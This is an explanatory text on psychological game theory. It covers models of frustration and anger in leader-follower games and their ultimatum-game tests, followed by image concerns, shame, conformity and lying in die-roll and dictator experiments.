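Anger can make people who have been disappointed give up money to hurt somebody. In 1939 the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues proposed that frustration leads to aggression, and Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019) expressed this idea mathematically in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*. One of their examples is Turing Pharmaceuticals, which raised the price of the drug Daraprim from $12 to $750 a dose in 2015. They suggest that a firm considering such an increase should allow for its customers' anger.

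### Frustration

Player i's frustration at a point h in the game is

F_i = max(E[π_i] − max_a E[π_i | h, a], 0)

E[π_i] is the payoff she expected at the start, given her beliefs and her plan. The term after the minus sign is the most she can still expect if she takes the best action a available at h. If she expected $5 and can now expect at most $1, her frustration is $4.

Disappointment is the gap between what a player expected and what she gets, whereas frustration is the gap between what she expected and the most she can still get. The difference matters in a game where Ann can either end play with $1 for each player or let Bob choose between $2 each and nothing for either. Suppose Bob expected Ann to end the game, and had planned to choose nothing for either if she didn't. If any drop in his expected payoff made him angry, letting him choose would anger him, because under his own plan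 he now expects nothing instead of $1. He might then carry out that plan to punish her. The formula rules out this absurd sequence because Bob can still get $2, so he isn't frustrated.

A frustrated player chooses the action that maximises

E[π_i | h, a] − θ_i · Σ_j B_ij · E[π_j | h, a]

B_ij is the amount of player i's frustration, F_i, that she blames on player j, and it can't exceed F_i. Each dollar that j keeps lowers her utility by θ_i · B_ij, so she will pay to reduce j's payoff if the cost is low enough. Nobody can be frustrated before anyone has moved, so the first mover maximises expected money.

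In this model, frustration changes what a person wants to do next but does not itself lower her utility. Guilt and disappointment, by contrast, are losses of utility that people try to avoid. Battigalli and colleagues accept that anger is unpleasant and that some people may stay out of the stock market to avoid it, but they left this out to concentrate on aggression.

### Whom to blame

The theory has three versions, which differ in how the player assigns blame:

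- **Simple anger:** she blames everyone for the whole of her frustration, whatever they did.
- **Anger from blaming behaviour:** she blames a person to the extent that a different action by that person would have left her better off.
- **Anger from blaming intentions:** she blames a person to the extent that she thinks he meant her to get less than he could have given her.

An example with four people separates them. Abe can stay out and get $4, or go in and get $5. If he stays out, Penny gets $5. If he goes in, Ben calls a coin toss, and Penny gets $5 if he is right and $1 if he is wrong. Ben and a bystander, Don, start with $5 each. If Ben is wrong, Penny can give up her $1 to make Abe lose $2, Ben lose $3 or Don lose $4.

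Suppose Penny expected Abe to stay out, but he went in and Ben called wrongly. Her frustration is 5 − 1 = 4.

| | Blame on Abe | Blame on Ben | Blame on Don | What Penny does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anger | 4 | 4 | 4 | hurts Don if θ is above 1/16 |
| Blaming behaviour | 4 | 4 | 0 | hurts Ben if θ is above 1/12 |
| Blaming intentions | 2 | 0 | 0 | hurts Abe if θ is above 1/4 |

With simple anger, she punishes Don because her dollar does the most damage to him. If she blames behaviour, she doesn't blame Don, who did nothing, but she can blame Ben, who could have called the toss correctly. If she blames intentions, she doesn't blame Ben either, because he couldn't know how the coin would land. She blames Abe for $2, because he knew that going in would cut her average payoff from $5 to $3 (assuming he expected no retaliation).

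None of the versions handles shared responsibility well. Suppose several people surprise a man by throwing buckets of water at him as he leaves a building. He would still have been soaked if any one of them had held back, so under the behaviour version he can't blame anybody. Battigalli and colleagues acknowledge that a real victim might blame them all.

### Refusing a greedy offer

In the mini ultimatum game described under reciprocity, the proposer splits $10 equally or claims $9, and the responder can refuse the remaining $1. The responder has only the proposer to blame, so simple anger and blaming behaviour imply the same choice. Refusing costs her $1 and the proposer $9, so she refuses if 9θF is greater than 1.

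Suppose she thinks a fair offer and a greedy offer are equally likely. If she plans to accept a greedy offer, she expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = $3. After a greedy offer she can get at most $1, so her frustration is 2. If she plans to refuse, she expects $2.50, so her frustration is 1.5. Planning to accept is therefore rational if θ is at most 1/18 (about 0.056), and planning to refuse is rational if θ is at least 2/27 (about 0.074).

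Between these values, no definite plan is rational. If she plans to accept a greedy offer, she expects more, and the offer makes her angry enough to refuse it; if she plans to refuse, she expects less and stays calm enough to accept. At θ = 1/15, her only rational plan is to accept with probability ⅓. Her frustration is then 1⅔, which leaves her indifferent between accepting and refusing.

Her beliefs about the proposer matter even more than her plan.

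| Her probability of a fair offer | Frustration if she planned to accept | Frustration if she planned to refuse | Accepting is a rational plan if | Refusing is a rational plan if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | always | never |
| ¼ | 1 | 0.25 | θ ≤ 0.111 | θ ≥ 0.444 |
| ½ | 2 | 1.5 | θ ≤ 0.056 | θ ≥ 0.074 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | θ ≤ 0.028 | θ ≥ 0.028 |

A responder who is certain she will receive a greedy offer always accepts it, however prone to anger she is. Her own expectations have no such effect in models of inequity aversion or reciprocity.

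Models of anger also rule out the "street fight" that models of reciprocity allow, in which a proposer claims the $9 even though he expects a refusal. The proposer moves first, so he has nothing to be frustrated about, and he offers the equal split if he expects a refusal.

### Threats that anger makes credible

If the responder's θ is at least 1/36, the game has an equilibrium in which the proposer splits the money equally because the responder would refuse anything less. A selfish responder's threat to refuse would not be credible. Battigalli and colleagues prove that, in games where one player moves and the other responds, a responder prone to anger gets at least as much money in equilibrium as a selfish one, provided that no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. They connect this result with some evolutionary psychologists' argument that anger developed as a bargaining tool.

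Anger doesn't guarantee a better deal, however. At any θ there is also an equilibrium in which the responder expects the greedy offer and accepts it. When θ is above 1/36, there is a third, in which she accepts greedy offers with probability 5/9 and the proposer makes them with probability

0.9 − 1/(40θ)

This is 40% at θ = 0.05 and 80% at θ = 0.25, so he is greedier towards a more irritable responder. This is because she has to be indifferent, and a more irritable responder is indifferent only if she expected little.

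If the responder's blame depends on the proposer's intentions, the equal split is no longer an equilibrium. Players in a sequential equilibrium never revise their beliefs about each other's plans, so she would treat a greedy offer as a mistake by a proposer who had meant to be fair, and she wouldn't blame him. This looks like a weakness of the equilibrium concept, since most people offered $1 instead of $5 would revise their opinion of the proposer.

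The general result also assumes that the proposer knows how irritable the responder is, and there is some support for this. Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues photographed responders before they learned anything about the game. Observers who saw only the photographs did better than chance at picking out the responders who later refused greedy offers.

In *Threats and Anger*, a 2025 lecture, Battigalli treats threats as the counterpart of promises, because both help to hold organisations together. Threats, like promises, can be self-fulfilling. For example, a responder with θ = 0.05 who thinks a fair offer is as likely as a greedy one has a frustration of at most 2 after a greedy offer. 9θF is then at most 0.9, so she accepts. If she first threatens to refuse a greedy offer, and is sure that the proposer believes her, she becomes certain of a fair one. A greedy offer then leaves her with a frustration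 of 4, so 9θF is 1.8 and she carries out the threat.

A broken promise can also provoke anger, because the promise raised the hopes of the person who received it. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) studied this in *Promises and Punishment*, using a hold-up problem in which the victim could pay to punish and the players could send one message before they began. Promises led to more cooperation, and broken promises led to costly punishment. Guilt alone could explain the cooperation but not the punishment. Someone who resents liars would also punish a broken promise, so the measured expectations matter for telling this motive apart from frustration.

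### Seeing the offer or imagining it

Experimenters can show the responder the actual offer before she decides (the direct-response method) or have her commit in advance to a reply for each possible offer (the strategy method).

If inequity aversion drives refusals, responders should make the same choice whether they see the offer first or commit in advance, as the strategy method requires. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's utility compares 1 − 8α with 0 in both cases, since her commitment takes effect only if the greedy offer arrives. Anger should make the two methods give different results. A responder who commits in advance accepts the $1, because nothing has happened yet and her frustration is zero. Once the offer arrived, she would get angry and break that plan, but the strategy method doesn't let her.

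Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, tested this with 352 students at Bocconi University, half of them responders. They also varied the responder's payoff from the fair offer, either €8 or €11, and kept the greedy offer the same. Before playing, responders guessed how many of the other proposers in the room would make the fair offer. The table shows the percentage of responders who accepted the greedy offer.

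| | Decided after seeing the offer | Committed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fair offer worth €8 | 51% | 73% |
| Fair offer worth €11 | 57% | 79% |
| Number of responders | 72 | 66 |

Responders were about 22 percentage points less likely to accept when they were responding to an actual offer. The difference is statistically significant, and neither inequity aversion nor reciprocity predicts it.

Among responders who saw the offer before deciding, those who refused had thought a fair offer 62% likely on average, compared with 42% for those who accepted. The theory predicts this pattern for them but not for responders who committed in advance, yet it appeared in that group too (67% against 51%). Aina and colleagues suggest that people can to some extent imagine being frustrated. A simpler explanation may be that people with strict ideas about fairness both expect fair offers and refuse unfair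 ones. The link between expectations and refusals was stronger among responders who saw the offer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The theory's prediction failed for the higher fair payoff. Responders thought a fair offer equally likely in both versions (54% when they were to see the offer), so those who could have had €11 expected more money and should have been angrier, but they refused no more often. The 2004 version of reciprocity also predicts more refusals in this case, because claiming the larger share is less kind when the alternative was more generous. Aina and colleagues point out that the €8 offer was an equal split, while the €11 offer gave the responder more than the proposer. Responders may have seen a proposer's decision not to offer an equal split as the worse offence, and people may be angrier about a broken moral rule than about money they had hoped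 for.

Earlier studies disagree about the two methods. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found more refusals with the strategy method, the opposite of the Bocconi result. The strategy-method experiments it covered asked responders for the lowest offer they would accept. Aina and colleagues suspect that this question makes people feel they are negotiating, so they name a higher minimum than they would really insist on.

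The theory also gives the right ranking in the 2003 experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, where the kindness formula wrongly ranked the 8–2 offer as more offensive when the alternative was 2–8 than when it was 5–5. Proposers made that offer 31% of the time when the alternative was 5–5 and 73% of the time when it was 2–8. A responder who predicted this and planned to accept would have expected about 4.1 points in the first case and 3.6 in the second, so her frustration at the offer would have been 2.1 and 1.6. However, the responders in the experiment had to commit to their answers before they learned the offer, when, according to the theory, they had nothing to be angry about.

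Some people expect fair offers because they value fairness, a problem that experiments can avoid by changing expectations directly. In 2009 Alan Sanfey told some students that a typical ultimatum offer was $4 to $5 and others that it was $1 to $2. The first group refused low offers more often, though the information may have taught them what was proper as well as what was likely. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found in 2011 that responders who had to wait before deciding accepted more low offers, which fits anger better than a fixed dislike of low offers.

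### Taking it out on a bystander

Under simple anger, people may attack somebody who had nothing to do with their frustration. Battigalli and colleagues illustrate this with Andy, a handyman, and Bob, his apprentice. On a good day each gets 2. On a bad day, say one in ten, Andy hits his thumb with a hammer and gets 1, while Bob still gets 2. Andy can accept this or take it out on Bob, which leaves both with nothing. With simple anger, Andy spares Bob if θ, his sensitivity to anger, is below about 0.56 and attacks him if it is above 0.625. If Andy blames behaviour or intentions, he always spares Bob. A reciprocal Andy does too, because Bob has no decision to make and so can't be unkind.

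Persson (2018), in *Testing the impact of frustration and anger when responsibility is low*, tested this situation in the laboratory. Subjects who got less than they expected reported negative emotions, as the theory assumes, but these emotions didn't affect their behaviour. In the working-paper version, *Frustration and Anger in Games*, he concluded that support for the theory was "only limited". Battigalli and colleagues read the result as evidence against simple anger and in favour of the other two versions. Aina and colleagues think it also counts against blaming behaviour, because the other person's choice in Persson's game contributed to the low payoff.

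Other subjects do punish people for bad luck. In a 2014 experiment by Mehmet Gurdal and colleagues, an agent chose between a safe and a risky investment for an investor. Many investors punished the agent for choosing the risky investment, but only when it turned out badly. This fits blaming behaviour and is hard to reconcile with blaming intentions, since the agent's intentions were the same whether the investment paid off or not.

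Some troubling evidence for simple anger comes from outside the laboratory. David Card and Gordon Dahl found in 2011 that American police receive more reports of men assaulting their wives when the local football team loses a game it was favoured to win. They explained this with Kőszegi and Rabin's model, in which a loss hurts more when people expected a win. That model accounts for the men's distress but not their violence, because it doesn't include a desire to hurt anyone. Simple anger does, even when the target didn't cause the frustration. Anger that depends on blaming someone's behaviour or intentions can't explain the assaults, because the wives had no influence on the game.

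The theory fits this case less closely than it seems to, because the formula counts only a player's own money or goods, and most fans lose neither when their team is beaten. To cover the case, a theorist has to treat the team's victory as if it were a payoff. Battigalli and colleagues accept that frustration has other sources. They mention customers who were furious in 2007 when Apple cut the price of the iPhone soon after they had bought one, and American voters who were angry about the 2008 bank bailout although they had not personally lost anything by it. Persson's subjects were calm people in a laboratory with small sums at stake, so his finding doesn't show that displaced aggression is rare at home.

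### Anger and clear thinking

In the theory, anger changes what people want but not how they reason. Two recent experiments suggest that anger may instead affect reasoning and leave preferences unchanged, at least when it is unrelated to the decision.

Bogliacino, Galaz-Villarroel and Laroze (2026), in *Engines of outrage*, tried four ways of making people angry. They showed subjects upsetting videos, asked them to recall events from their lives, gave them a malfunctioning version of Tetris, and unexpectedly took money from them. All four raised reported anger, and the videos and memories raised it most. None changed how much risk subjects took, how much they cheated, or how biased their recommendations were. Subjects couldn't pay to hurt somebody they blamed, so the experiment didn't test the theory's main prediction. The results do count against the broader idea that angry people behave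 worse in general.

Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos (2023), in *Anger impairs strategic behavior*, looked at reasoning instead. They asked some students to write about an event that had made them angry and others to describe their usual evenings. The students then played ten rounds of a "beauty contest" in groups of three. Each picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and £10 went to whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average. If the others average 50, a good choice is around 30. Players who expect the others to reason this way should go lower still, and in the only equilibrium everyone picks 0. Doing well therefore depends on predicting the others' choices, and a wish to punish them gives little reason to choose any particular number.

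Angry students chose numbers further from the best reply and earned significantly less. The estimated share of players who didn't think about the others at all rose by 9 percentage points, or more than 30%. In a second experiment, students who wrote about something sad played no worse than the control group, so the effect seems specific to anger.

People also seem to anticipate how anger will affect others. In a 2014 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas, a subject could anger an opponent before a contest by making him stay behind to do boring tasks. Angry opponents did better in a contest of strength and worse in one that required thought, and subjects chose to anger them when it would hurt their performance. The theory could represent the extra strength by letting a player's payoffs depend on his frustration. It can't represent the poorer thinking, because it assumes that an angry player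 works out the consequences of each action as well as a calm one. In an interview with Bocconi University, Battigalli said that psychological game theory can't yet model such effects, though he expects work on particular applications to lead to models that can.

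## Reputation, shame and lying

A taxi passenger who feels no guilt might still tip because she doesn't want the driver to think she is stingy. She will never see him again, so his opinion can't affect her materially, but she still cares about it. Her motive depends on what the driver will conclude about her afterwards, unlike guilt and anger, which depend on what somebody expected beforehand. Economists call such motives image concerns.

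### Deeds and character

A person may care whether others think he has done something bad. Battigalli and Dufwenberg write his utility as

u = π + θ · (p_good − p_bad)

where p_good and p_bad are the probabilities that an observer, given whatever she finds out, assigns to his having behaved well and badly. In the trust game where Bob can share, for $10 each, or grab $14, sharing is worth 10 + θ and grabbing 14 − θ if Ann will learn what he did, so he shares if θ is above 2. If she can't learn anything about his choice, it doesn't affect her opinion, and he grabs at any θ. Steven Tadelis called this motive shame. Guilt from blame is a close relative, but it also depends on how much Ann had hoped to get.

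In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox compared trustees whose betrayal the trustor would discover with trustees whose betrayal would stay hidden. More trustees betrayed the trustor when the betrayal would stay hidden, although the money was the same. Simple guilt doesn't depend on being found out, so it predicts no difference.

A person may also care what others infer about his character. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example is

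u = π + θ_I · (good deeds − bad deeds) + θ_R · (the observer's estimate of θ_I)

θ_I measures how much he really cares about doing good, and θ_R how much he wants to seem to care. Suppose a good deed costs $3, θ_I is 4 for half the population and 0 for the rest, and everybody's θ_R is 1. The caring half do the deed for its own sake. If nobody else did it, an observer would estimate θ_I at 4 for people who did it and 0 for people who didn't. Someone who cared nothing for the deed would then gain 4 in reputation for $3, and would do it too. If everybody did it, the estimate would fall to the average, 2, which isn't worth $3. In equilibrium, a third of the uncaring do the deed, and the observer's estimate for anyone who does it is 3.

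If a charity now pays $1 for the deed, all the uncaring people will do it, and the estimate falls to 2. The caring people gain a dollar but lose a dollar's worth of reputation. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed in 2006 that payment can reduce a good deed's value as a signal so much that fewer people do it.

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim used a similar idea in 2009 to explain why so many people split money equally in dictator games. In their experiment, a computer sometimes replaced the dictator's choice with a gift of nothing or almost nothing, and the recipient couldn't tell when this had happened. The more often the computer did this, the more dictators chose to give that same amount.

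### Dressing like everyone else

Bernheim had proposed a theory of conformity in 1994, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg illustrate with clothes. People's taste for bright colours, t, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the fashionable taste is 1. Each person chooses a colour c, and her utility is

−(t − c)² − (1 − t_c)²

where t_c is the taste that others attribute to someone wearing c. She dislikes wearing a colour she doesn't like, and she dislikes seeming to have unfashionable taste.

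In one equilibrium, everybody wears 1. Someone with a taste of 1.8 then loses 0.8² = 0.64 by dressing against her taste but loses no status, because dressing like everyone else reveals nothing about her taste. If others assume that anybody who dresses differently is an extremist with a taste of 0 or 2, she would lose 1 in status by wearing 1.8, so she conforms.

The convention depends on this harsh judgement. If others assumed her clothes matched her taste, she could wear 1.4 and lose only 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so she would stop conforming. The convention also depends on others not knowing her taste. If they would learn it anyway, her clothes couldn't affect her status, and she would wear 1.8.

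### A die that only one person sees

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced what has become the standard task for studying lying. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the number. They received that many Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to roll again to check that the die was fair. Only the first roll counted, so a die left on the desk was not evidence of a lie.

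Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), who borrowed the title *Lies in Disguise*, modelled the task as a psychological game. Let x be the payoff for the number a subject really rolled, from 0 to 5, and y the payoff she claims. Her utility is

u = y − θ · E[max(y − x, 0) | y]

The last term is the amount by which an observer who knows only y, such as an experimenter or a tax inspector, expects her to have cheated. Once she has made her claim, x does not affect her utility, so she minds being suspected of cheating but does not mind cheating itself.

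Universal honesty can't be an equilibrium at any θ. If observers believed everybody told the truth, someone who had rolled a six could claim a 5 and collect 5 francs without raising suspicion.

Universal lying is not an equilibrium either if θ is above 2. If everybody claims 5, the observer learns nothing about the roll from the claim and expects cheating of (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/6 = 2.5. Claiming 5 is then worth 5 − 2.5θ, which is negative. A player would rather claim 0, which is always worth 0 because it cannot overstate the roll.

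For θ above 2, people must therefore lie in some other pattern. If all six claims occur, each must be worth the same, or people would avoid the worse ones. A claim of 0 is worth 0, so the suspicion attached to each claim y must cancel out the money, which means that the observer expects cheating of y/θ. With θ = 3, this is 1.67 for a claim of 5, which happens if a quarter of the people with each lower roll claim 5. Out of every 24 people, four roll a five and five others, one from each lower roll, falsely claim 5, so the suspected cheating averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/9 = 1.67. Working down through the other claims in the same way gives the third column of the table. The last column shows what 389 first-time participants in Zurich claimed. Honest reports would have been 16.7% in every row.

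| Claim | Cheating the observer suspects | Predicted share of claims (θ = 3) | Actual share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 26.8% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Everybody in this equilibrium has the same θ, yet some tell the truth, some claim the maximum and some tell a partial lie, claiming more than they rolled but less than 5. Even someone who really rolled a five ends up with a utility of 0, because other people's lies make her claim hard to believe.

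The close match is only limited support for the model, because θ = 3 is a convenient choice and the model has many other equilibria whenever θ is at least 1. In one, everybody claims 0 because observers would assume that anyone who claimed more had rolled a six. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg prefer the equilibrium in the table because nobody in it lies to her own disadvantage. But people may sometimes tell such lies. When Verena Utikal and Fischbacher gave the task to nuns in 2013, none reported either of the two highest-paying numbers.

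### Letting the observer see the roll

Suppose now that the observer learns x as well as y. She no longer has to guess, and the subject's utility is

u = y − θ · max(y − x, 0)

Each franc she claims falsely earns her 1 and lowers her utility by θ. She tells the truth if θ is above 1 and claims 5 if θ is below 1, so she no longer tells partial lies.

With θ = 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which everybody claims 5 when the roll is private, since 5 − 2.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 is more than 0. When the observer can see the roll, everybody tells the truth. The subject faces the same choices and monetary payoffs in both cases, and the observer takes no action, so in a standard game showing the observer the roll would make no difference.

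Experiments confirm that what the observer learns affects behaviour. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018), Uri Gneezy, Agne Kajackaite and Joel Sobel had subjects draw a random number and paid them according to the number they reported. More subjects told partial lies, which fall short of the most profitable report, when the experimenters couldn't observe the number drawn than when they could.

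Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, ran a similar test with 288 subjects in Nottingham. Subjects drew a chip numbered from 1 to 10 and were to claim that many pounds. Some drew it from an envelope. Others drew it on a computer that recorded the number, then took their coins from an envelope on a desk they had chosen, and left without meeting anyone. In this second group, the experimenters could see that someone had lied but not who. Even so, claims were much lower when the computer recorded the draw.

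Nobody in the recorded group claimed less than they had drawn. Of those who lied, about 60% took the full £10 and about 40% took less. These partial lies contradict the formula, which rules them out when the observer knows the truth. They make more sense if discomfort grows faster than the amount of cheating. For example, someone whose discomfort was 2/9 of the square of that amount would add 2 to whatever she rolled, up to the maximum allowed.

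### Disliking lies or disliking suspicion

A person might tell the truth because she hates lying, whatever others think of her. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated the share of honest subjects from the 6.4% who reported the roll that paid nothing. If nobody lies to get nothing, these people are honest, and about as many honest people should have rolled each of the other five numbers, which makes about 39% in total. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would claim the maximum whatever they rolled.

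Abeler and colleagues combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. The average was 0.23 on a scale where 0 means a group earns what honest people would and 1 means everybody claims the maximum. So subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. The suspicion formula predicts this, because multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the suspected cheating by ten.

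They then ran experiments to separate the explanations. In one, subjects drew a high-paying or a low-paying chip and reported which they had drawn. When 10% of the chips were high-paying, about 39% of the people who drew a low-paying one lied about it. When 60% were high-paying, about two thirds lied. A wish not to be suspected of lying can explain the increase, because a claim to have drawn a high-paying chip is more believable when most chips are high-paying. A pure dislike of lying can't explain it, since the lie is the same in both cases.

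Another experiment tested whether people lie because they think others do. By asking subjects to imagine different results, the experimenters raised their average guess of how many earlier participants had claimed the high payment from 41% to 62%. The share who claimed it themselves fell from 55% to 49%, not a significant change. This counts against conformity as an explanation of lying, although with 340 subjects the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 15 percentage points.

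Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. Models with only a reputation for honesty often predict that everyone will make the same claim, which never happened in the 90 studies. They illustrated the combination with a die that pays 1 to 6:

u = y − 3 · (1 if she lied, 0 if not) − θ · (share of liars among people who claim y)

The weight θ is spread evenly across people between 0 and 12. In equilibrium, about 15% of those claiming 5 and 37% of those claiming 6 are liars. Someone who rolled a 1 claims 6 if her θ is below about 4.5, claims 5 if it is between 4.5 and 6.7, and tells the truth if it is above 6.7. The predicted shares of people claiming 1 through 6 are 7%, 13%, 17%, 17%, 20% and 27%, close to the average of the earlier studies. The formula does less well at predicting the effect of higher stakes. If the payoffs were ten times larger and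 the costs stayed the same, almost everyone with a low roll would lie, so the costs have to grow with the payoffs.

The idea that people fear suspicion is hardest to reconcile with how they behave when they are anonymous. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave some students an envelope of five coins to pay themselves from. The students then dropped the sealed envelope, with any remaining coins, into a box by the door, so that nobody could link a claim to a person. Of these students, 33% took all five coins, compared with 29% of students whose envelopes the experimenters could trace, and the difference is not significant.

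Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that a person may care what an observer would conclude if there were one. This makes the theory harder to refute, since experiments that hide subjects' claims would no longer test it. The theory still implies that recording the roll should affect what people claim, as it did in Nottingham, where subjects were also anonymous. They also point to a 2015 study by Julian Conrads and Sebastian Lotz, in which subjects reported the results of four coin tosses and more of them claimed the maximum when they had more anonymity.

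The theory also assumes that observers know how people lie. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had claimed, 61% expected no more than a sixth of the claims to be fours. Claiming a four therefore disguised a lie better than it would in equilibrium. People who had taken part before were more suspicious and lied more. Among 111 students who did the task twice, the share claiming a five rose from 32% to 52%.

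Some people take less money than they could even when taking the maximum requires no lie. When 34 students could choose a payment of up to 5 francs, without rolling a die, five took less than the maximum. They may not have wanted to look greedy.

### Leaving quietly

People will also pay to avoid being judged. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let subjects in a $10 dictator game take $9 and leave instead. The other person then got nothing and never found out about the game. About a third of the subjects left.

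No outcome-based motive explains leaving with $9. Someone who wanted only money would keep the $10, and someone who cared about the other person would keep $9 and give her $1. Guilt can explain it. If the recipient knows about the game and expects $3, keeping everything is worth 10 − 3θ, giving $3 is worth 7 and leaving is worth 9. Anyone whose sensitivity to guilt, θ, is above ⅓ therefore leaves, including people who would have given $3 if they had been unable to leave.

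The wish not to look selfish explains paying to leave the game equally well, since a recipient who doesn't know about the game can't think badly of the dictator. In a second study, the recipient would not have learned about the game even if the dictator played it, and almost nobody paid to leave. Both explanations predict this too, because a recipient who never hears of the game expects nothing from it and can't think badly of the dictator.

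### Not wanting to know

In 2007 Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave dictators a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. The dictators didn't know whether taking the $6 would leave the other person with $5 or only $1, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Many didn't click, and dictators took the $6 more often than when they knew from the start that taking it would leave the other person with only $1. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

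An altruist would always click, since the information could only help her choose. Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele attribute the avoidance to a concern for self-image, where the person is her own observer. If someone learns that the $6 comes at the other person's expense and takes it anyway, she has to conclude that she is selfish. If she never looks, she can go on thinking that she might have done the right thing. In their experiments, many people looked at the other person's payoffs only after making their decision, and some paid to remain ignorant. Laziness can't explain either result. The motive also differs from that of patients who refuse a medical test because they are afraid of what will happen to them.

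People may protect their opinion of their own abilities in a similar way. Suppose a student thinks her ability is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and her self-esteem is the square root of her estimate. If she sleeps well before an exam, the result will reveal her ability, and her self-esteem will average ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If she stays up all night, a bad result will prove nothing about her ability, and her self-esteem will remain at √50, or about 7.1. She therefore stays up unless a good result is worth enough to her in other ways. Rachel Mannahan modelled this kind of self-handicapping in 2019.

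A person can also choose what to learn. Rimbaud and Soldà (2024), in *Avoiding the cost of your conscience*, studied this choice in an online trust game. The trustor's payoff from staying out was either high or low, and the trustee didn't know which. That payoff was a clue to what she expected, so a trustee who cared about her expectations had a reason to find out. He could consult two free sources of information. One could reveal only that the payoff was low, the other could reveal only that it was high, and either might tell him nothing.

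Rimbaud and Soldà classified 44% of trustees as caring about the trustor's expectations, based on their decisions in the game. About 60% of these trustees chose their information in a way that let them return less money on average. The design doesn't show why these trustees cared about expectations, since returning more to a trustor who had given up more could reflect guilt or some form of reciprocity.

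The result is relevant to the choice between the two guilt formulas for the taxi passenger, one based on the driver's real expectation and the other on her belief about it. If her guilt depends on his real expectation, she gains nothing by fooling herself and should want the most accurate information she can get. If it depends on her belief, she can reduce her guilt by avoiding evidence that he expects a lot. Most of the trustees who cared about expectations behaved as if only their own belief mattered.
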